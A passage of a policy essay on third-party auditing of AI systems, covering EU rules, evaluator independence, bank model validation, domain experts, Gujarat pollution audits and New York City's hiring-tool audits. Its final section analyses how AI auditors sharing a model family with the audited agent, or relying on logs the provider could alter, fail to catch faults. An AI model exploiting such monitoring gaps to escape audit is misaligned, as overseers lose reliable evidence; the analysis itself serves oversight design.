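A looser draft federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated in Congress, would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Licensing can keep out small groups with unusual skills, and an agency may not yet know what to test applicants on. But without licensing, some other rule has to stop a company from hiring an incompetent or friendly evaluator.

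Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, some high-risk systems are assessed by their developers and others by notified bodies, which are organisations that national authorities approve to check products. The triage assistant could fall into either group. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, and Article 43 has developers assess their own systems for nearly every use on that list. The main exception is biometric systems, some of which need a notified body. But if the assistant is a medical device, EU device law may require a notified body anyway. The vendor would choose and pay that body, as in Illinois, but could choose only from those the authorities had approved. The device rules already apply. The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028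 for AI in regulated products.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) asks companies that make the most capable general models to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A company does not need independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified ones and failed. The EU's AI Office has since held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

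ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages AI. The requirements cover the auditing organisations' competence and how they run their audits. Compliance is voluntary. The certificate concerns a company's management system, so a vendor could hold one and still sell a triage assistant that misses strokes.

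The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) found problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation in the AI assurance market. It proposed a consortium to prepare for an AI assurance profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), which also examined professionalisation, found the field fragmented and its work largely ad hoc. A professional body could expel bad auditors, but expulsion would matter only if customers or the law required auditors to be members.

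### Objections

Some critics fear that audits will protect companies better than they inform the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, supports outside assessment in principle, but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could have this effect. Such a system could also miss the most important sources of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. CDT cites New York City's law on AI hiring tools as one that seems to have been too narrow to change much.

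A company can advertise a good result that does not address people's concerns. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups using an American Civil Liberties Union method. Raji and colleagues observe that this did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its photographs. A hospital vendor could similarly advertise an audit of its data security to buyers who were worried about strokes.

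Supporters often reply that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition mentions Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the example also supports the critics, because Andersen approved the books even though it was an outside firm with a very valuable reputation and an established profession behind it.

A better reply is to change what auditors publish and who checks them. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard form. A conclusion would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, such as after a major update. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. These rules would make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a general endorsement, though many buyers will read only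 the vendor's summary.

Legislators could also make auditors liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are. Liability would give them a strong reason to be careful, but perhaps also to promise less. *Independent evaluations*, part of the work on AI accountability by the NTIA, a US government agency, records one commenter's view that audits would then need to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Such an audit could check whether the vendor retested after each update, but not whether the assistant is safe enough for frightened patients, which matters more to the hospital.

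Other critics doubt that the present auditors are independent. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that AI companies not own or govern the organisations that send embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. The forum also has a longer set of rules for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have large gaps. He says they do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. He also says they require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the audited company but do not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and that they allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

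Stricter rules could close most of these gaps, and the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would close some. Bak-Coleman's other objection is harder to meet. An evaluator may soften a report to be invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her much the same. She quotes them as saying "We have to be careful" in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). No code of conduct for evaluators can remove this pressure, because the company controls the invitation, but a law could if it guaranteed access or had someone else assign the auditor.

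Requiring strict independence also makes it harder to find enough auditors. Many people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. A rule against anyone with a past job, a consulting contract or a friend in the industry would exclude a lot of the people who could do the work. The six companies in the accord all need an auditor by the end of December, and METR already has staff at two of them.

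Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could pool their experts or subcontract, and that accreditation could have several tiers and specialities. Desai notes that attacking a model and assessing a company's controls take different skills, and that an audit may need both. A mixed team could also include people with industry ties, if it disclosed those ties and somebody without them had the final say. These measures would not produce experts quickly, however, and even experts have to work with immature methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure is still notoriously difficult.

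The most serious practical objection to outside audits may be that their scope is too narrow, since an auditor can report honestly on a small question while nobody examines the larger one. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction, and want auditors to be able to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. Developers are more guarded. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, values third-party assessment "when implemented in appropriate contexts" as a complement to internal work, and says the right mix of the two depends partly on how much expertise a company has in-house.

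Even the broad version mainly concerns the companies that make the most capable models. An auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic could thoroughly examine the model underneath the triage assistant and never learn that the hospital had switched off the assistant's warnings, or that the hospital's patients describe chest pain in Portuguese.

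## The case for compliance officers and domain experts

The people most likely to notice either problem work at the hospital. The compliance officer can ask who switched off the warnings, and the emergency doctors hear every day how their patients describe chest pain. The compliance officer should test the triage assistant because the hospital is accountable for how it uses the assistant, and the doctors should test it because they know which answers are dangerous. The officer may well lack the doctors' knowledge, and the doctors may well have no say in what the hospital buys.

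### What a duty to oversee requires

Suppose the compliance officer has to confirm to the hospital's board that the assistant is safe to use. An officer who can't test it can only pass on the vendor's answer, which gives the board no more evidence than the vendor's own claim. If the officer could type in fifty old cases and compare the assistant's advice with what had been wrong with the patients, the board would at least have some independent evidence.

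Lucas and colleagues justify their evaluation tool partly by citing the EU's AI Act. They read the Act as requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems can interpret the outputs and certify compliance. They infer that, in practice, the Act requires evaluation tools that non-engineers can use.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers how developers, which the Act calls providers, build and supply high-risk systems. Human overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to "duly monitor its operation", partly so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions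 for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Neither duty applies yet, because the postponement became law on 27 July 2026 through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. The triage assistant could fall under either date, depending on whether EU law treats it as a medical device.

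Lucas and colleagues' inference is weaker than they suggest. These provisions require overseers to understand and monitor a system but do not mention certifying it. A hospital could probably comply by giving the job to a senior triage nurse, training the nurse in the assistant's known weaknesses, and having an IT engineer run any tests as part of the "necessary support".

The two articles also leave much of the choice to the developer. Under a clause of Article 14 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer identifies some oversight measures and the deployer carries them out. activeMind.legal's *Article 26* has a matching clause that leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for implementing the measures "indicated by the provider". These clauses don't stop a compliance officer from testing the assistant without asking its developer, but the Act is written as if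 the developer has already worked out how a hospital should oversee it.

A practical version of the inference is more convincing. People can't notice unexpected performance unless they know what to expect, and the vendor's brochure is a poor guide. A nurse who had tried the assistant on a hundred old cases might know that it was weak on abdominal pain in elderly patients, and would check those cases more carefully. But the nurse probably won't run such a trial if it requires programming.

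Even a good test of the assistant's answers would not show that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address oversight requirements, such as the one about automation bias. A hospital could know the assistant's error rate precisely and still have nurses on the night shift who click "confirm" on every recommendation. To find out whether nurses catch the assistant's errors, the hospital would have to test them together, perhaps by inserting wrong recommendations and counting how many the nurses reversed.

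The vendor is badly placed to run that test. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and deployers, and argues that the focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Here the context includes the night shift, which the hospital can change but the vendor can't.

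### Model validation in banks

Banks offer a precedent for having one group build a model and another check it. These models are complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of such models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

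The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by people with the necessary expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. Standing matters because a correct criticism is of little use if the lending department can ignore it.

Validators examine a model's design and assumptions, and compare its outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers defaulted. They also keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change. Validation generally comes before a bank first uses the model. If the bank urgently needs it sooner, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

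The guidance also covers models that banks buy. Even if a vendor withholds its code or data, someone inside or outside the bank should validate the product and keep checking its accuracy. The hospital is in much the same position with the triage assistant. It can compare outputs with outcomes without seeing the code, though this is harder for a hospital than for a bank. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower has defaulted, but a patient whom the assistant wrongly sends home may go to a different hospital.

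This precedent supports separating the two jobs better than it supports giving the second to compliance officers. The guidance stresses technical knowledge and modelling expertise, so a bank that followed it would have statisticians challenge the work of other statisticians. A compliance officer could make sure that this happened and that somebody acted on the results, but would seldom be the right person to make the challenge.

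The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. They treat conflicts of interest between the development and validation teams as something to manage, but they think the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on which part of the organisation the reviewers work in.

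A larger gap is that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover a chatbot that answered customers' questions about loans. The three agencies planned to request information about how banks use these newer systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three and the supervisor of national banks.

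Supervisors have since published advice for their own examiners. In September, the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, released questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework, mainly for generative AI and agents, which suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. Examiners can judge risk by those consequences rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. The triage assistant would rank as high risk by that test, even if its software were basic.

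But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards, and that banks may adjust how independent their checks are to suit each use. So neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework requires a bank to have independent people test a chatbot before customers rely on it.

The hospital's compliance officer would also lack full independence, because the officer works for the organisation that wants the system, though not for the vendor. The hospital may have bought the assistant because it cannot find enough nurses, and the manager who signed the contract may outrank the officer. If the officer reports after a month that the assistant misses strokes, that manager will have to explain the purchase.

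The hospital's interests are probably closer to the patients' than the vendor's are, since the hospital treats the people harmed by bad advice and may be liable for the harm. But the hospital will find bad test results harder to accept once it has paid for the assistant and reorganised the department around it. The compliance officer's test is therefore most valuable before the hospital signs the contract.

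A compliance officer's standing matters here as much as it does in a bank. An officer who can delay the launch and speak directly to the board can achieve a lot with a simple test. When banks involve internal auditors, the auditors generally judge whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it. A small hospital may have nobody to spare for such a review, but several hospitals could share one reviewer, who would also depend less on any one of them.

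### What experts know that engineers do not

A tester has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a 70-year-old woman reports nausea and an aching jaw, and the assistant advises her to see a dentist. The reply is fluent and polite and fits what she typed, so an engineer or a compliance officer might well pass it, but an emergency doctor would want to rule out a heart attack. The doctor can also judge how much a mistake matters. A table of results would count sending this woman home as one error, the same as sending home a patient with a sprained ankle, even though her case could be fatal.

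Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) observed in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* that expertise also affects the criteria. In the summer of 2025, the lead researcher spent 12 weeks on a small team at a US university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The researcher watched about 71 hours of work and interviewed the three developers and the teaching experts who had helped them.

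The developers first drafted scoring criteria from online advice about good practice, but found the result too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts made the draft criteria more descriptive, compared the chatbot's answers with an AI judge's scores, and tried out the chatbot. They disagreed with the judge's scores for some answers.

One developer estimated that the team's own criteria would score six out of ten and that expert help could raise this to about nine. That was a guess, and the experts' edits were mostly minor, partly because they could not change a criterion and immediately see the effect on the scores. They also often lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. The study is good evidence that these developers lacked knowledge they needed, but weaker evidence that short workshops can supply it.

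In an earlier paper, *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), some of the same researchers compared criteria written by experts, lay users and language models. They recommended involving experts early, but also using the complementary strengths of lay users and models. At the hospital, the doctors could first list dangerous mistakes, and patients could then say whether they would understand the advice.

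Better software might make the experts' work easier. *LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for people who build AI tools for online counselling. Counsellors and developers work together to write instructions for a model, generate answers from several models and score them. Evaluators see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. AI judges can score the same answers, and the platform calculates how far the people and the judges agree. In an earlier project, five professionals and one AI judge rated 253 email subject lines written by 11 models.

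The researchers also interviewed six domain experts and three developers. The experts said the platform was intuitive and that they could write instructions and run evaluations without outside guidance. Both groups liked having a shared workspace instead of passing documents back and forth.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. The researchers who reported the interviews had built the platform with design help from practising counsellors, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the nine interviewees or what they asked them. The reported answers are about convenience and cooperation, and users can like a tool that doesn't help them catch more mistakes. Experiments with user auditors test more directly whether a tool helps people catch mistakes.

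A developer or a hospital also has to decide who counts as an expert. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where the state requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Fifteen of them already used AI in their teaching. The researchers showed the educators real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook. The educators then sketched tools that would help them find problems.

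Their concerns about culture fell into five groups:

- false statements
- superficial references to Hawaiian culture
- Western accounts of history
- images that left out the islands' diversity
- portrayals of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past

Outsiders would miss some of the problems that the educators found. One teacher noticed that ChatGPT had confused two traditional stories about Maui, one about finding the islands and the other about the sun. Most of the educators found a puzzle that mentioned pineapples offensive, because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i. An outsider might see the pineapples as a harmless local detail.

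Local knowledge also shaped the tools. One group wanted to see who had written a source and who had taught the author, because they judged traditional knowledge by its line of teachers. An ordinary citation checker would not show who taught the author. Other participants wanted to see which perspectives an answer included and omitted, or wanted a way for teachers and pupils to flag harmful content.

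But the educators did not all see the same harms. Some people in the second workshop thought the pineapple puzzle was fine, and participants there had never heard of the 'ohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp that the AI had drawn wrongly. Many teachers in Hawai'i have recently moved from the mainland, so a developer could consult several qualified teachers and still not hear about the problem. The workshops also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

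The study has clear limits. The workshops produced sketches, not a working tool, and each session began with a short talk that touched on bias in AI, which may have prompted some of the concerns. But the disagreements are hard to attribute to the talk, since every group heard the same one.

Doctors disagree too, as the disputed triage answers showed. The hospital won't discover these disagreements if it asks one senior doctor to define the right answers, and averaging several doctors' opinions may hide them. It would do better to record them, because a confident answer from the assistant deserves extra suspicion where doctors disagree.

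### Experts who advise and experts who decide

A critic could object that consulting experts changes little, even if they know things engineers don't, because the developers use that knowledge but still make the decisions. Much of what happened in the university project supports this objection.

The chatbot's developers needed examples of good teaching advice, so they paid 18 experts to hold more than 130 conversations with a simulated lecturer. Because these were too few to train the chatbot on, the developers generated 1,000 artificial conversations modelled on the real ones. They did not have time to evaluate the artificial conversations directly before training on them. One expert said they were giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it was trying to take their job.

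The developers had asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but later took over the scoring too, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. Their technical lead also suspected that a criterion on which most scores were perfect might not be important, because it did not help tell two models apart. Discounting such a criterion makes sense when choosing between models, but it would be dangerous in a safety audit. Even if every assistant on the market tells patients with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, the hospital should still check that next year's version does.

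However, the developers took over the scoring largely because the experts found it too tedious. Rating the answers meant reading whole conversations, deciding which criteria applied and justifying each score. One expert could manage only two or three of the simulated conversations at a time before they became repetitive. A formal right to decide would not have made the work less dull. The experts might have kept doing the scoring if they had rated only a random sample of answers, plus any on which the developers and the AI judge disagreed.

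Szymanski and colleagues propose regular checkpoints at which experts review the system, expert review of artificial data, and consent forms that state how a project will use the experts' contributions. These measures would make consultation fairer, but developers could still overrule the experts. The objection is probably stronger for commercial vendors. The experts in this study trusted their university colleagues and said they would have been less comfortable helping a for-profit company.

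It would be better for the experts to work for the deployer. If the hospital's own doctors write the rubric, the vendor can argue with it but can't quietly drop a criterion. The doctors can also recommend that the hospital not buy the assistant, which gives the vendor a reason to listen. They would still need the compliance officer's standing with the board, or the hospital might ignore their recommendation as it does other advice from busy staff. They would also need evaluation software that the vendor does not control.

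Checking an AI in stages would give physicians a real decision to make, at least at first. For example, an AI might prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list. A physician would have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the AI's decisions after they were made, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

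The first stage is the only one in which a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, and it covers only 100 patients. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200. There is about a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients is affected, in which case the physicians would move on to the next stage without seeing the problem. After 500 patients, the chance that no such mistake has occurred falls to about 8%, but by then some patients may already have used the wrong treatment.

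That may be a reasonable risk with acne creams, because most mistakes will do little lasting damage and the short list rules out many of the worst ones. The hospital could also use stages for its triage assistant but should make the first one much longer, because a doctor who reviews a missed stroke the following week can improve the rubric but can't help the patient. The hospital should also check who pays the reviewers, since physicians employed by the vendor would have the same conflict of interest as its engineers.

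## Does an auditor's independence change what is reported?

An auditor who depends on the audited company for income has a reason to go easy on it, and the best evidence that auditors do so comes from factories in India. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and file a report with the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking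 all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when factories lose control over their auditors. Working with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new audit terms and kept the other 240 on the old ones.

Under the new terms, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

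The researchers also checked audits done under the old terms by having the colleges re-measure pollution at some of the other 240 factories, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new terms cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

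Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new terms. So the new terms didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Factories with the new terms also polluted less than those with the old terms. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit, so a factory slightly over it had little reason to clean up. Part of the difference in average pollution comes from a few extremely dirty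 factories under the old terms. The researchers think these factories' readings were genuine, but when they capped the most extreme ones, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each change contributed. They have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since reported pollution at the factories with the new terms jumped just when that pay began. They also think the changes depend on one another. An auditor who earns a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and still report falsely, and one who faces checks but needs the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient. A reform that changed only who pays AI auditors might therefore achieve much less than an 80% fall.

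### What carries over to AI

Many AI auditors have the same incentives Gujarat's auditors had under the old terms. Illinois, for example, will let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, though they caution their results may not hold in other industries. A clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposed could copy two of the changes made in Gujarat by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

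The re-measurement is much harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, everyone agreed on what to measure. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later using the same method. If an auditor's readings were repeatedly lower than the second team's, the auditor was probably cheating.

Two honest auditors of the triage assistant could easily disagree. The vendor might have updated the assistant between their tests. The auditors might have used different answer formats, which completely changed some models' results in the asthma example, or consulted doctors who disagreed with each other. A regulator that cut an auditor's pay over such differences would often be penalizing the auditor for bad luck.

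Some parts of an AI audit are more like sampling a chimney, because they can be repeated. If the auditor kept the exact questions, the model version and all the answers, somebody else could rerun a random fifth of the test. A hospital could take 200 past patients with confirmed strokes and count how many the assistant would have sent to the emergency department. Reruns would expose invented results, which seem to have been the main problem in Gujarat, but they wouldn't reveal that an honest auditor had used an easy test, because it would give much the same result again.

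Random assignment would also be awkward for AI audits. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and each visit took about a day. But few organisations can audit the most capable AI models, and METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors could stay with a client for more than a year where its business takes a long time to learn. That would save effort but also give them longer to make friends with the client's staff.

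Finally, Gujarat's regulator could penalize factories. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten factories in the sample. An honest report on the triage assistant would probably change less if neither the vendor nor the hospital had to act on it.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of AI tools that score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had the tool audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

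The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate of 0.4 by the men's 0.5 gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median.

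US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibited it. Illinois has gone further with amendments that, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January.

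The city's rules define a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" (Lam, Lange and colleagues, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024). In practice, an independent auditor is an expert with no financial stake in the company or the outcome. The employer still hires the auditor, much as the factories did under Gujarat's old terms. The rules also don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out. If a recruiter ignored every woman the tool recommended, a test of the tool alone would not reveal it.

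Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. The city takes this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy identical software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Outsiders can rarely see how an employer weighs a score, so they can rarely challenge its decision about whether the law applies.

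For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Eighteen employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. The study shows how little an applicant could find out, but it can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might have sent applicants the notice by email. It might also have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

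Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but the researchers suspected that employers were publishing good audits and withholding bad ones. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they reasoned that a published audit showing discrimination could attract lawsuits, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to withhold the audit, even though that breaks the law. The city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An independent auditor can't do much about this, because the employer sees the results before deciding whether to publish them.

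Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, later collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by 11 known auditors. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors hired by employers did report some unwelcome figures. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a single audit contains many ratios.

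However, 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for most. If all the applicants with missing data in an audit belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

Some audits used data that had little to do with the employer. The rules let auditors pool data from several companies, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the scores came from a random-number function. Random scores will be roughly equal between groups whatever the real tool does, so an honest auditor could publish them without learning anything about the tool.

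One auditor gave tools pass marks, and the researchers found no published audit in which a tool had failed. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may not have published the failures. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. Auditors told them that they struggled to get the data they needed.

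### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's consumer protection agency enforces the city's AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one. The agency struggled particularly when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

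Thirty-two companies are too few to show how many of the city's employers break the law, and a possible violation may turn out not to be one. The Comptroller also examined the agency rather than the hiring tools, so the review doesn't show whether the tools discriminate.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144 shows that independence can't make up for careless checking. The city's agency presumably had no financial reason to favour the employers, yet it missed most of what the Comptroller's team found. DLA Piper mentions inaccurate compliance reviews and problems with how the agency handled complaints. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI carries out audits under the law.

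New York City required auditors to be independent but left employers in charge of much else, including whether to have an audit at all. It has no comparison like the one between Gujarat's two groups of factories, so nobody knows what its auditors would have reported if someone other than the employer had chosen and paid them.

### Grading independence from 0 to 3

New York's rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, think this is too crude for AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little supervision. An outside firm may use an AI to do the checking, and that AI may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. The firm may also rely on logs that the audited company could have changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York's definition of independence covers neither problem.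 They would score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

| Score | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI and the audited system share? | Who could have altered the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, but not the system |
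| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing records before sealing them |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor gets its data separately | Only someone who can defeat the security hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the individual scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a high score elsewhere shouldn't compensate for a weakness, because anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one.

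Suppose the vendor of the triage assistant pays an outside firm to audit it. The firm has an AI judge score the answers, using the same model family and tools as the assistant, and works from logs that the AI provider holds. The firm scores 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so the audit gets a grade of 0, the same as an assistant that reviews itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander also give 0 for shared components to their own examples of auditors that use the audited system's model family. If the firm used a different version of the model, it would score 1 for shared components under their table, and the audit's grade would rise to 1.

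If emergency doctors marked the answers by hand, the audit could score 3 for shared components, because doctors share no software with the assistant. But its grade would still be 1, because the provider could have altered the logs. The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach would presumably score no higher, since OpenAI held the transcripts.

OpenAI's transcripts were also incomplete at first. The grade would not capture this, because a record can be safe from tampering and still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a separate statement of what it covers and leaves out.

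Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a numerical example of their scheme, using an imaginary agent that checks invoices against orders. An internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, counting only the kinds of fault that show up in such logs.

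Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9% from assumptions rather than measuring it. They assume that each agent misses one fault in ten and that 90% of those misses have a cause both agents share. Out of 1,000 faults, the first agent would miss 100. The second agent would miss 90 of these for the same reason and catch nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average. They then assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which leaves 5.9 of the 100. They warn against treating such figures as expected detection rates for real systems, and other values they consider plausible give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

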